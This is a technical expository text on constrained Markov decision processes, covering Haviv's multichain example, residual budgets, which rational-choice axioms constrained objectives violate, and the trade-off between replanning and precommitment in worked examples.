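Haviv's original example, in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, has the same layout as the running example, but the process runs forever and both reward and cost are long-run averages. From $x$, the process moves with equal probability to chain 1 or to a state $y$. A chain here is a set of states that the process never leaves after entering, and it keeps revisiting every state in the set. The agent's only decision is at $y$, where it chooses action $a$, which leads to chain 2, or action $b$, which leads to chain 3.

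Each step earns nothing in chain 1, 10 dollars in chain 2 and 20 dollars in chain 3. Each chain contains some bad states, and the expected share of time in bad states, as judged from $x$, may be at most 0.125. The share is 0.2 in chain 1 and 0.1 in chain 3. With action $b$, the expected share is therefore

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 0.2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.1 = 0.15,$$

which is over the limit. Action $a$ is feasible (so the share in chain 2 can be at most 0.05), and the agent has to choose it. But an agent that starts at $y$ would choose $b$, because chain 3 pays twice as much as chain 2 and its share of 0.1 is within the limit. As Chong and colleagues point out, the bad states in chain 1 are what rules out action $b$, although a process that has reached $y$ will never enter chain 1.

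Cost already incurred cannot explain this case. The steps between $x$ and $y$ have no weight in an average over infinitely many steps, so they could not use up any of the limit.

### Why long-run averages need separate chains

Haviv's problem is "multichain", meaning that the process can settle into different groups of states and cannot move from one group to another. For long-run averages, the effect depends on this structure. Suppose the running example restarts at $x$ after every round and continues forever, with a limit of 3 on the average cost per round. An agent at $Y$ has avoided $U$ in this round, but it will visit $U$ in about half of all later rounds. The long-run average cost per round is therefore $u/2 + 2q$ whether the process starts at $x$, $U$ or $Y$. The same values of $q$ are feasible from each state, and the same one is best, which is $q = \tfrac12$ when $u = 4$.

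In general, if each policy leads to a single chain regardless of the starting state, its long-run averages do not depend on where the process starts. No branch is ever permanently ruled out, so no unrealised branch can influence the choice.

With a finite horizon, the split is permanent even without separate chains. The running example ends after one round, so an agent at $Y$ cannot visit $U$ later. Discounted totals can have the same problem even if the process eventually returns to $U$, because later visits count for less than an immediate one would have, and the total depends on the starting state.

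Separate chains also matter when comparing an expectation constraint with a path-wise constraint, a limit that every realised history must meet. In *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, Ross and Varadarajan (1989) found that the two are equivalent for certain classes of average-cost problems but lead to different feasible and optimal policies in many others. If a stationary policy produces a single chain, the average cost along almost every path equals the expected average, so there are no low-cost paths to offset high-cost ones. For multichain problems, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) has to treat each maximal recurrent class (a largest set of states that the process can keep revisiting) separately.

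Multichain problems are common where safety is a concern. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) considers an agent that has to reach a target while keeping the probability of entering an unsafe region low. Because the process can end up in either of two separate places, the target or the unsafe region, such a problem is multichain by definition, and Haviv's effect can arise in it.

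### The residual budget

Although the original plan may not be optimal at $Y$ under the original limit, it is optimal there under a different one. That limit is the residual budget, and one can calculate it for any history $h$ that the plan reaches with positive probability $p$. Let $k$ be the cost that the agent has incurred on the way to $h$, and let $m$ be the plan's expected total cost on the branches that miss $h$. If $C_h$ is the expected cost from $h$ onwards, the constraint at the start is

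$$p\,(k + C_h) + (1-p)\,m \le d.$$

Solving for $C_h$ gives

$$C_h \le d - k + \frac{1-p}{p}\,(d - m).$$

The right side is the residual budget. The term $-k$ accounts for cost already spent, and the last term for the other branches. If these cost less than $d$ on average, the budget at $h$ grows, and if they cost more, it shrinks. (With discounting, the whole right side is divided by the discount factor that applies at $h$.)

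The original plan is optimal from $h$ onwards under the residual budget. If a better continuation stayed within that budget, substituting it into the original plan would improve the plan and still satisfy the constraint at the start. This is impossible because the original plan was already optimal.

In the running example, $p = \tfrac12$, $k = 0$ and $m = u$, so the residual budget at $Y$ is $3 + (3 - u) = 6 - u$. The condition $4q \le 6 - u$ then gives the planned $q$ for every $u$. In Haviv's example, the residual budget at $y$ is $0.125 + (0.125 - 0.2) = 0.05$, so action $b$, with its share of 0.1, is no longer feasible.

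Chong and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for long-run averages. If a policy passes their test for optimality at $x$, which combines Bellman's equation with conditions on the multiplier, it remains optimal at every state it can reach, provided the limit there changes to account for the other branches. In Haviv's example, the limit changes from 0.125 to 0.05, and the difference of 0.075 is the amount by which chain 1 exceeds the original limit. Chong and colleagues describe this difference as slack that the process has "spent" in going from $x$ to $y$, which is a little misleading because the process used up nothing on the way.

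Their theorem does not strictly cover Haviv's example. One condition of the test is that the reward plus the multiplier times the slack must average to the same constant in every chain the policy can reach. In chain 1, the reward is zero and the share of bad states exceeds the limit, so with any nonnegative multiplier the constant would have to be zero or less. In chain 2, the reward is 10 and the share is within the limit, so the constant would have to be at least 10, which contradicts the bound from chain 1. The residual budget of 0.05 is still correct, because it follows from the constraint by arithmetic and the argument about inserting a better continuation does not use this condition.

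Chong and colleagues also show that, when the test does apply, Bellman's equation holds at every reachable state with the original multiplier. The obstacle to optimality at a later state is feasibility under the original limit. Similarly, in the running example with $u = 4$, the multiplier is 2.5 at $x$, at $Y$ with the residual budget of 2, and at $Y$ with a fresh limit of 3. The best $q$ is $\tfrac12$ in the first two problems and $\tfrac34$ in the third, so the behaviour changes even though the multiplier does not. With $u = 0$ the multiplier does change, from 0 at $x$ to 2.5 after a fresh start at $Y$.

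The residual budget depends on what the plan does on the other branches. If the agent can switch off the heating at $U$, as in the earlier variant with $u = 4$, the best plan lowers the expected cost at $U$ from 4 to 2. The residual budget at $Y$ then rises from 2 to 4, so the agent can drive fast every time. But switching off the heating is worthwhile only because it allows more reward at $Y$, so one has to solve for both choices together.

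After a report of rocks, the rover's residual budget is $5 + (5 - 2) = 8$, just enough for tunnel A. The 2 is the cost of entering tunnel A after the other report, and it applies only if the plan enters tunnel A in that case. Ho and colleagues conclude from this example that subproblems with residual budgets are sure to lead to the optimal policy only if one already has an optimal policy. The residual budget therefore explains well why the plan was optimal, but it is not by itself a method for finding the plan.

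### When the branch is unlikely

The factor $(1-p)/p$ becomes very large when $p$ is small. In the running example with $u = 2$, the residual budget at $Y$ is 4 if the agent reaches $Y$ with probability $p = 1/2$, but 12 if $p = 1/10$. When the other branch is over the limit, the budget shrinks as $p$ falls. With $u = 4$, it is 2 at $p = 1/2$ and zero at $p = 1/4$. Below 1/4, no plan is feasible.

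Chong and colleagues illustrate the first of these effects with a lottery example they call "squander or save". A person wins with a small probability $\varepsilon$. A winner can squander the money or save it, and a loser can buy a yacht or go without. Each of these four choices leads to a different chain, with a fixed level of enjoyment and a fixed share of time spent broke. The expected share of time spent broke must be at most 0.3. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) uses the same numbers in a shorter version of the problem.

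| Outcome | Choice | Enjoyment | Share of time broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win | save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose | buy a yacht | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose | no yacht | 10 | 0.2 |

Since losing is almost certain, a plan to buy the yacht after losing would exceed the limit. Without the yacht, a loser is broke 20 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.1 of the limit unused. The residual budget after a win is then

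$$0.3 + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} \cdot 0.1 = 0.2 + \frac{0.1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Squandering leaves the winner broke all the time, which is a share of 1, so it fits the budget if $\varepsilon \le 1/8$. Chong and colleagues give a threshold of 1/11. That figure follows if the extra slack from the losing branch must cover the whole share of 1, without counting the original 0.3. But at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which is above 1/11, the plan to squander after a win and go without a yacht after a loss has an expected share of $0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.2 = 0.28$, which is within the budget of 0.3.

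Someone who has won and solves the problem again with the limit of 0.3 would save, but the original plan was to squander after a win. The limit hardly restrained that plan. If the chance of winning is one in a thousand, the residual budget after a win is 100.2, while the share of time spent broke can never exceed 1. Chong and colleagues stress that winners may squander because they are so rare, not because they are wealthy.

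However, the example depends on the person not randomising. Buying the yacht adds 10 units of enjoyment for an extra share of 0.2, or 50 per unit of share. Squandering adds 20 for an extra 0.95, or about 21 per unit. A person who can randomise would therefore use the slack on the yacht first. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best plan is to save after a win and, after a loss, buy the yacht with probability about 0.64. Its expected enjoyment is 17.75, compared with 14 for the plan to squander. If the yacht raised enjoyment only from 10 to 12, squandering would again be the better use of the slack, even with randomisation. A large unused margin on the likely branch therefore leaves room for recklessness on the unlikely one, but whether the optimal plan includes it depends on the other possible uses of the margin.

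### Dependence on the starting state

The starting state can also be random, and the same averaging then applies across the possible starting states. Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 but adds $-1$ to a second total. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns 1 and adds $+1$ to the second total. The expected second total must be at least zero. For simplicity, only the first step counts.

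Let $\beta$ be the probability of starting on the left, and $p$ the probability that the agent stays there. The constraint is

$$\beta(p - 1) + (1 - \beta) \ge 0.$$

Staying earns less than moving, so the best $p$ is the smallest that satisfies the constraint, which is $(2\beta - 1)/\beta$ when $\beta$ is above 1/2 and zero otherwise. If the process always starts on the left, the agent must always stay. If it starts there 60 per cent of the time, the agent should stay with probability 1/3, and at 50 per cent or less it can always move. The best action for an agent in the left state therefore depends on how often runs start on the right, even though the agent gains nothing from those runs. This CMDP has no uniformly optimal stationary policy, meaning one that is optimal for every starting distribution.

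Some constrained problems do have uniformly optimal policies. In the simplest, the limit is so loose that the best unconstrained policy meets it from every state. For deterministic stationary policies under a uniform-feasibility constraint, *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023) derives a recursive equation that links a CMDP to smaller ones, each of which has a uniformly optimal feasible policy within its own restricted set of policies.

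The dependence on the start is easy to overlook because an optimal policy can look like an ordinary rule that assigns an action to each state. Carpentier and colleagues show that problems with an expectation constraint on the final state have optimal rules that depend only on the current state, but the initial state and the constraint level are implicit parameters of these rules. In the running example, neither $x$ nor $u$ appears in the rule "drive fast with probability 1/2 at $Y$", but 1/2 is correct only for a process that starts at $x$ with $u = 4$ and a limit of 3.

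## Which axioms of rational choice does a constrained objective break?

An agent that only maximises expected reward never shows the reversals at $Y$. Decision theorists have identified the conditions a ranking must satisfy for a reward function to reproduce it. A CMDP violates three of them: independence, continuity and memorylessness. When the agent has used none of the limit before reaching $Y$, as in the running example, the reversal comes only from the violation of independence.

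### The axioms behind a reward function

The axioms concern lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. The notation $A \succsim B$ means $A$ is at least as good as $B$, $A \succ B$ means $A$ is strictly better, and $A \sim B$ means the two are equally good. The lottery $pA + (1-p)C$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms in the 1940s. Bowling and colleagues state them as follows.

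- Completeness: for any $A$ and $B$, either $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both.
- Transitivity: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
- Independence: for any $C$ and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$.
- Continuity: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$ for some $p$ from 0 to 1.

A ranking satisfies all four exactly when it orders lotteries by expected utility, for some utility function $u$ on histories. Completeness and transitivity put the lotteries in order. Independence makes the utility of a lottery the average of the utilities of its outcomes, and continuity ensures that a single number per outcome is enough. (Without continuity, utility becomes a list of numbers in order of priority.)

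Given a utility for whole histories, one can define the reward of a step as the utility it adds to the history so far. Bowling and colleagues point out that this reward generally depends on the entire history. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a further axiom, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) uses memorylessness. Here $e \cdot A$ denotes the lottery $A$ with the event $e$ placed before every history in it. Memorylessness requires that, for each event $e$, either $e \cdot A \succsim e \cdot B$ exactly when $A \succsim B$, for all $A$ and $B$, or $e \cdot A \sim e \cdot B$ for all $A$ and $B$. The second case covers events after which nothing matters, such as the end of the process.

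Bowling and colleagues instead use an axiom they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. For every step $t$ there is a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t \cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t \cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,A.$$

If the ranking has a utility function, this rearranges to $u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$. Placing $t$ first multiplies every utility difference by $\gamma(t)$, so $\gamma(t)$ is a discount factor that may vary from step to step. With $\gamma(t) = 1$, an agent facing a fair coin toss between two histories doesn't care which one $t$ comes before.

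Their main theorem is that a ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly when there is a reward $r$ on single steps with $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$. Abel and Ho (2026) restate this theorem in *The syntax and semantics of goals* and list constrained objectives among those that can express preferences no such reward can. By the theorem, any such preference must break at least one of the five axioms.

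### A mixture that reverses the choice

In the running example with the limit of 3, we can mix each of the two actions at $Y$ half and half with an outcome that has no reward and no cost.

| Lottery | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 4 | no |
| Careful | 10 | 0 | yes |
| Half fast, half nothing | 10 | 2 | yes |
| Half careful, half nothing | 5 | 0 | yes |

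Fast driving alone exceeds the cost limit, so careful driving ranks higher. Mixing halves the expected cost of fast driving and brings it within the limit. The mixture with fast driving then ranks higher because it earns more reward. This reversal violates independence, which requires the ranking to stay the same when both options are mixed with the same outcome in the same proportion.

These mixtures, drawn as a decision tree, are the running example with $u = 0$, where $U$ is the costless outcome. The plan to drive fast at $Y$ is "half fast, half nothing" when judged from $x$ and "fast" when judged from $Y$. The violation of independence is therefore the same reversal as in the previous section.

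Mixing with a high-cost outcome has the opposite effect, so when $u = 4$, the plan with $q = \tfrac34$ is feasible at $Y$ but not at $x$.

The need to randomise itself violates independence. If $A \succsim B$, independence implies that no mixture of $A$ and $B$ is better than $A$, because replacing the $B$ part with $A$ cannot make the mixture worse. With $u = 4$, always careful ranks above always fast at $x$, since always fast is infeasible. Independence then implies that their even mixture is no better than always careful, but the mixture earns 7.5 within the limit, while always careful earns 5.

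### From independence to sequential consistency

The same link holds for decision trees in general. Take two plans that differ only after a history $h$, which both reach with probability $p$. As judged from the start, each plan is a lottery over whole histories:

$$D(\pi) = pA + (1-p)C, \qquad D(\pi') = pA' + (1-p)C.$$

Here $A$ and $A'$ are the lotteries that the plans give once $h$ has occurred, and $C$ is the lottery over the branches that miss $h$, which is the same for both plans. Under independence, $D(\pi) \succsim D(\pi')$ exactly when $A \succsim A'$. This is sequential consistency if the agent at $h$ ranks whole histories as it did at the start. Conversely, we can draw any pair of mixtures as a tree like this one, so an agent that is sequentially consistent in every such tree, with the same ranking throughout, satisfies independence.

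The argument compares whole histories, including the part before $h$, but an agent that solves a fresh problem at $h$ considers only what comes next. The two rankings agree only if the past does not affect the comparison, which memorylessness guarantees. The two axioms therefore correspond to the two ways a limit can change between the start and a later state. It can depend on cost on other branches because independence fails, and on cost already incurred because memorylessness fails.

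Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, adds an axiom of dynamic consistency to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. This axiom only compares plans before and after the agent chooses an action. It doesn't apply once chance has picked the next state. In the running example, a constrained agent satisfies the axiom at $x$ because leaving $x$ incurs no cost, so the expected totals are the same just before the move and just after it, before the outcome is known. The agent's preference reverses when it learns that it has reached $Y$. Ruling out reversals at that point also requires independence, which Pitis assumes too.

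The agent might be able to avoid the inconsistency by using a different ranking at $Y$. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) allows the ranking of continuations to depend on the entire history so far, as when a person's wealth or habits affect their tastes. Its dynamic consistency axiom requires only that if two plans agree until the next state, and the first plan's continuation is at least as good as the second's in every possible next state, then the first plan is at least as good overall.

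Even this freedom isn't enough for a CMDP. Let $u = 4$ and take the earlier variant in which the agent can switch off the heating at $U$, which lowers the cost there from 4 to 1 and the reward from 0 to $-3$. Judged from $x$ with a limit of 3, the four deterministic plans are as follows.

| Heating at $U$ | Driving at $Y$ | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | careful | 5 | 2 |
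| on | fast | 10 | 4 |
| off | careful | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| off | fast | 8.5 | 2.5 |

Careful driving is better with the heating on, because fast driving would then exceed the limit, and fast driving is better with the heating off. But an agent at $Y$ has the same history in both cases. If it ranks fast at least as high as careful, Haskell's axiom implies that "on, fast" ranks at least as high as "on, careful", which is wrong. If it ranks careful at least as high as fast, the axiom implies that "off, careful" ranks at least as high as "off, fast", which is also wrong. To avoid both errors, the ranking at $Y$ would have to depend on what the agent planned to do at $U$ as well as on the history.

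The residual budget has this dependence. It is 2 at $Y$ if the plan leaves the heating on and 5 if the plan turns it off, so fast driving, at a cost of 4, fits only in the second case. Choosing the budget this way makes one given plan optimal at $Y$, but it does not make the ranking of all plans consistent. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) has a similar result for risk-averse problems. Under certain assumptions, it constructs a stage-by-stage risk measure from a given policy, and that policy is time consistent under the new measure even if it is not under the original objective.

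### Continuity and memorylessness

A constrained objective breaks continuity. Suppose that, under the limit of 3, $A$ has a reward of 20 and a cost of 3, $B$ has a reward of 10 and a cost of 3, and $C$ has any reward and a cost of 4. Then $A \succ B \succ C$, because $A$ has a higher reward than $B$ and $C$ is infeasible. The mixture $pA + (1-p)C$ has an expected cost of $4 - p$, which exceeds 3 for every $p$ below 1, so all these mixtures rank below $B$. At $p = 1$ the mixture is $A$, which ranks above $B$, so no $p$ gives the indifference that continuity requires.

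The same jump occurs in the choice at $Y$. Driving fast with probability $\tfrac34$ meets the limit exactly and ranks above careful driving, which ranks above always driving fast. Every mixture of driving fast with probability $\tfrac34$ and always driving fast has $q$ above $\tfrac34$, so it is infeasible.

Memorylessness fails when the agent has already used up part of the cost limit. Driving fast at $Y$ with probability $q = \tfrac12$ earns 15 and costs 2, so on its own it ranks above careful driving. If a detour on the way to $Y$ costs 2, the total cost is 4 for $q = \tfrac12$, which exceeds the limit, and 2 for careful driving. Careful driving now ranks higher, and memorylessness forbids this reversal. Subtracting past costs from the limit fixes this but does not restore independence, because the lotteries in that axiom already range over whole histories, including their past costs.

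Surprisingly, a CMDP satisfies temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor for both reward and cost, or 1 if there is no discounting. The expected reward on the left side of the axiom is then

$$\frac{r(t) + \gamma R(A) + \gamma R(B)}{1+\gamma},$$

where $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the expected total rewards of the two lotteries. Swapping $A$ and $B$ changes nothing, so the right side has the same expected reward. The same holds for cost. Any ranking that depends only on the expected totals must therefore be indifferent between the two sides.

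This does not contradict a further theorem by Bowling and colleagues, in which memorylessness is equivalent to a slightly relaxed version of their fifth axiom. The theorem assumes the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and a CMDP breaks two of them, independence and continuity. Those two violations, rather than the fifth axiom, are why no reward function represents a constrained objective.

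### The example in the paper on the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues give an example in which a CMDP breaks independence and continuity. An agent chooses L or R twice, which gives four histories, each with a base reward $r_1$ and a secondary reward $r_2$. The objective is to maximise expected $r_1$ while keeping expected $r_2$ at zero or more.

| History | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | $-1$ |
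| LR | 0 | $-1$ |
| RL | 1 | $-1$ |
| RR | 0 | $+1$ |

The counterexample to independence compares $A = \tfrac12 \mathrm{RL} + \tfrac12 \mathrm{RR}$ with $B = \mathrm{LL}$. The expected $r_2$ is 0 for $A$ and $-1$ for $B$, so only $A$ is feasible and it ranks higher. Each is then mixed with RR in equal parts. The mixture with $A$ has an expected $r_1$ of $\tfrac14$ and an expected $r_2$ of $\tfrac12$, while the mixture with $B$ has $\tfrac12$ and 0. Both mixtures are feasible, and the one with $B$ has the higher expected $r_1$, so the ranking reverses. This part of the argument is correct, and it depends on RR being feasible.

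The continuity example keeps $A$, sets $B = \tfrac12 \mathrm{LR} + \tfrac12 \mathrm{RR}$ and $C = \mathrm{RR}$, and describes $C$ as infeasible. But in the table, RR has an $r_2$ of $+1$, so it is feasible. Its $r_1$ is 0, the same as $B$'s, so $B \sim C$ and continuity holds for these three lotteries with $p = 0$. The text also compares $A$ with mixtures of $B$ and $C$, whereas the axiom compares $B$ with mixtures of $A$ and $C$.

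Both slips are easy to fix. Let $C$ be LL, LR or RL, each of which has an $r_2$ of $-1$. The mixture $pA + (1-p)C$ then has an expected $r_2$ of $-(1-p)$, so it is infeasible for every $p$ below 1. At $p = 1$ the mixture is $A$, which earns $\tfrac12$ while $B$ earns 0. No mixture is exactly as good as $B$, so the conclusion that CMDPs violate continuity still holds.

### Does a CMDP rank infeasible options at all?

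All these examples assume that a feasible lottery ranks above an infeasible one. Bowling and colleagues assume this explicitly, as do Roijers and colleagues in their survey. But one could object that a CMDP only specifies which feasible policy is best and doesn't rank policies outside the limit. On this reading, the agent at $Y$ isn't allowed to drive fast, but it doesn't prefer careful driving to fast driving.

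The objection is correct that every reversal involves an infeasible option. If two lotteries and their mixtures with a third are all within the limit, only expected reward determines the ranking, and mixing multiplies the difference in expected reward between the two by $p$ without changing its sign. Leaving infeasible lotteries unranked also breaks completeness. One could restore it by treating them all as equally bad or ranking them by how far they exceed the limit. The counterexamples hold either way because they never compare two infeasible lotteries.

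The reversal also appears in the agent's choices, without any need to rank infeasible options. For choices, independence requires that mixing every option with the same outcome leave the choice unchanged. Offered "careful" and "fast" at $Y$, a constrained agent chooses careful, the only feasible option. But if each option is mixed half-and-half with a costless outcome, the agent chooses the mixture containing fast.

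One can still say that the agent's preferences are only about reward, and satisfy independence, while the set of permitted options changes. That moves the violation from the preferences to the permissions. Whether the agent may drive fast at $Y$ then depends on what would have happened at $U$, and its plan at $x$ still differs from its choice after a fresh start at $Y$. So the objection affects how to describe the inconsistency, but the agent's behaviour is the same. (Whether that behaviour is irrational is a separate question, since some philosophers defend agents who break independence.)

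### A weaker condition that is still enough

Full independence is more than an agent needs in order to have a policy that stays optimal. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, use a one-way version. If $A \precsim B$, meaning that $B$ is at least as good as $A$, then

$$pA + (1-p)C \precsim pB + (1-p)C.$$

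Mixing may turn a strict preference into indifference, but it may not reverse it. They call this condition "consistency", although it concerns mixtures rather than time. They call full independence "convexity" and continuity "interpolation".

They prove that if a ranking is complete, transitive and consistent in this sense, some deterministic policy is optimal at every history the agent can reach. The result assumes a finite horizon and finitely many actions and observations, but the environment may depend on the whole history. The proof works backwards, as Bellman's method does. Each action leads to a mixture of histories, and by the one-way condition, improving the continuation after any of them cannot make the mixture worse. The agent can therefore keep the later choices it has already found and pick the best action given those.

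Completeness and transitivity alone do not guarantee such a policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe an agent that wants to use a certain action as rarely as possible, unless the history is certain to begin in a particular way. In that case, it wants to use the action as often as possible. No plan can guarantee that beginning, so the best initial plan avoids the action. But once the history has begun that way, the best continuation uses it.

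Constrained objectives also fail the one-way condition, since careful driving is better than fast driving when the two are compared on their own but worse when they are compared within the mixture. With $u = 0$, the best $q$ is 1 at $x$ and $\tfrac34$ at $Y$, so no policy is optimal at both. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for such a policy to exist, since with $u = 3$, $q = \tfrac34$ is optimal at both.

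Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the need for randomisation in CMDPs, and the lack of uniformly optimal policies, to violations of both independence and continuity. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that continuity is not needed for optimal policies to exist, so the failure of independence matters more. Shakerinava and colleagues reach the same conclusion about continuity from their results on lexicographic objectives, which violate only that axiom.

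If all infeasible lotteries count as equally bad, a limit of zero on a cost that is never negative satisfies the one-way condition, because under such a limit a mixture is feasible only if both of its parts are. Full independence still fails, because mixing each of two feasible lotteries with the same infeasible one produces two infeasible mixtures, which rank equally even if the original lotteries had different rewards.

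Colaço Carr and colleagues give a related example with an event of unacceptable risk. The agent ranks lotteries in which the event has zero probability by expected utility. It ranks all other lotteries below these, and a higher probability of the event is worse. (This requires the constant $\beta$ in their formula to be negative.) This ranking is consistent in their sense, so an optimal policy exists at every history. But if the agent cannot reduce the event's probability to zero, it treats all policies that minimize that probability as equally good, however much they differ in utility.

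## Is the changed choice a mistake, and what does replanning cost?

Replanning means solving the problem again at the current state, with the original limit, and following the new solution. Precommitment means keeping to the plan made at the start. In the running example, an agent that replans chooses $q = \tfrac34$ at $Y$ whatever $u$ is. The two approaches compare as follows when judged from $x$.

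| $u$ | Reward, precommitment | Cost, precommitment | Reward, replanning | Cost, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 8.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 8.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 3 | 8.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 3 | 8.75 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 |

With $u = 0$, the replanning agent gives up 1.25 units of reward to lower a cost that was already within the limit. With $u = 6$, its expected cost is 4.5, which is 50% above the limit.

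These figures don't settle whether replanning is a mistake, because they are calculated from the standpoint of $x$, which an agent at $Y$ might reject. Whenever the two approaches differ, the replanning agent also gets either a lower cost or a higher reward. In some problems, though, replanning leaves the agent worse off however things turn out, which is a stronger objection to it.

### A sure loss

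Osogami and Morimura (2012), in *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems*, use an earlier version of their traveller example. The traveller goes from A to C, either through B or through a second intersection, B′. From B′, one road goes straight to C and a detour goes through B. Getting from A to B takes 10 minutes directly and 15 minutes through B′. As before, traffic is busy with probability 0.2, and the traveller finds out only on reaching B or B′.

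The traveller wants the shortest expected journey, subject to a limit on the entropic risk measure, which gives extra weight to long delays. If $X$ is the total journey time in minutes, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{0.1} \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{0.1 X}\big] \le 130.$$

| Strategy | Expected time | Risk measure |
|---|---|---|
| through B | 72.0 | 104.0 |
| through B′, then straight to C | 75.2 | 127.8 |
| through B′, then the detour | 77.0 | 109.0 |
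| through B′, then the detour if normal, straight to C if busy | 71.2 | 127.8 |

The last strategy is the best plan, so the traveller drives to B′. If traffic is normal, the detour is still best. If traffic is busy, the risk measure for the planned road is now 143.9, and only the detour meets the limit. A traveller who replans therefore takes the detour in either case and reaches C five minutes later than if they had driven through B.

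The limit in this example is equivalent to an expectation constraint. Since the logarithm is increasing, the risk measure is at most 130 exactly when $\mathbb{E}[e^{0.1X}]$ is at most $e^{13}$. If the state records the time elapsed, the traveller's problem is a CMDP with a cost of $e^{0.1X}$ on arrival.

Osogami and Morimura allow only deterministic policies. If the traveller could randomise, then on replanning in busy traffic they would take the originally planned road with a probability of about 0.115. The loss would no longer be certain, but the journey would still take about 76.3 minutes on average, compared with 72 through B.

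A small change to the running example produces a sure loss even with randomisation. Let $u = 0$, let careful driving cost 3 instead of 0, and suppose the agent can drive fast only if it buys a toll tag at $x$ for 1 unit of reward. Buying the tag and driving fast earns 9 at an expected cost of 2, while going without the tag earns 5, so the agent buys it. But at $Y$, driving fast with probability $q$ has an expected cost of $3 + q$. If the limit is reset to 3 there, $q$ must be 0, and the agent never uses the tag. On both branches, it has the same cost as an agent that never bought the tag, and 1 unit less reward.

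Osogami and Morimura go further and warn that a consistent trader could take infinite wealth from an inconsistent agent. They base this on an analogy with a story by the psychiatrist George Ainslie, in which a woman sells her winter coat cheaply every spring and buys it back at a high price every autumn. For constrained agents, a reversal alone isn't enough to support this claim. The toll-tag seller can profit repeatedly only if the agent treats every round as a new problem with its own limit and never learns that it won't use the tag.

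The constraint isn't essential to the traveller's loss either. In their later paper, Osogami and Morimura drop it and let the traveller minimise the average of the worst 20 per cent of journey times. Replanning still leads the traveller to take the detour whatever the traffic.

### Conditions under which replanning changes nothing

Osogami and Morimura also give conditions, one on the objective and one on the constraint, under which an optimal policy stays optimal. The objective has to be "optimality-consistent". Roughly, if one option is sure to look at least as good as another at the next step, and may look strictly better, the agent must rank it higher now. Expected reward satisfies this condition.

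Osogami and Morimura show that a constraint can guarantee consistency for every objective only if it is "non-decreasing", meaning that a policy that satisfies it now also satisfies it in every state that may come next. A fixed limit on the highest possible cost has this property, because new information can rule out outcomes but cannot add any. A limit on expected cost lacks it. In the running example with $u = 0$, always driving fast has an expected cost of 2 at $x$ and 4 at $Y$, so the policy can meet a limit at $x$ and exceed it at $Y$.

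As stated, the theorem is slightly too strong. Suppose the highest possible cost is limited to 5 today and 10 tomorrow. This constraint is non-decreasing, but an agent that plans for a cost of 5 today may switch tomorrow to a better policy with a cost of 8. Ruling this out requires that any policy feasible in every possible next state also be feasible now. Fixed limits, such as one on the highest cost, usually meet this condition, and so does a fixed limit on expected cost, because an average of numbers below 3 is below 3.

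### Is the constraint at fault?

In *On constrained Markov decision processes*, Haviv called the failure of Bellman's principle a drawback of this form of constraint, one that limits on each realised path do not have. According to Chong and colleagues, he thought an agent at $y$ should intuitively choose the action with the higher reward. He accepted that this action breaks the limit as judged from $x$, and concluded that this is the wrong kind of limit to impose.

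Chong and colleagues first defend the constrained optimum. They argue that Bellman's principle, as Haviv quotes it, does not require the limit to stay the same, so a plan that is optimal under the residual budget satisfies the principle. They then admit that this argument would probably not satisfy Haviv, and they call his complaint "a legitimate concern" because the later limit depends on a chain that the process can no longer enter.

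In their view, a constraint should cover only what the decision-maker can control. An agent at $y$ has no influence on whether the process enters chain 1, so chain 1 should not count against it. This is reasonable if the limit is meant to judge the agent's decisions, but less so if it is a budget. An electricity bill includes the energy used in traffic jams, even unavoidable ones. If the limit in the running example applied only at $Y$, the expected total cost from $x$ would be $u/2 + 1.5$, which grows without bound as $u$ increases.

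In *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, Shapiro (2008) requires decisions to ignore impossible scenarios. He presents this requirement as a reasonable consideration rather than a condition of rationality, and notes that a policy that violates it can still be carried out.

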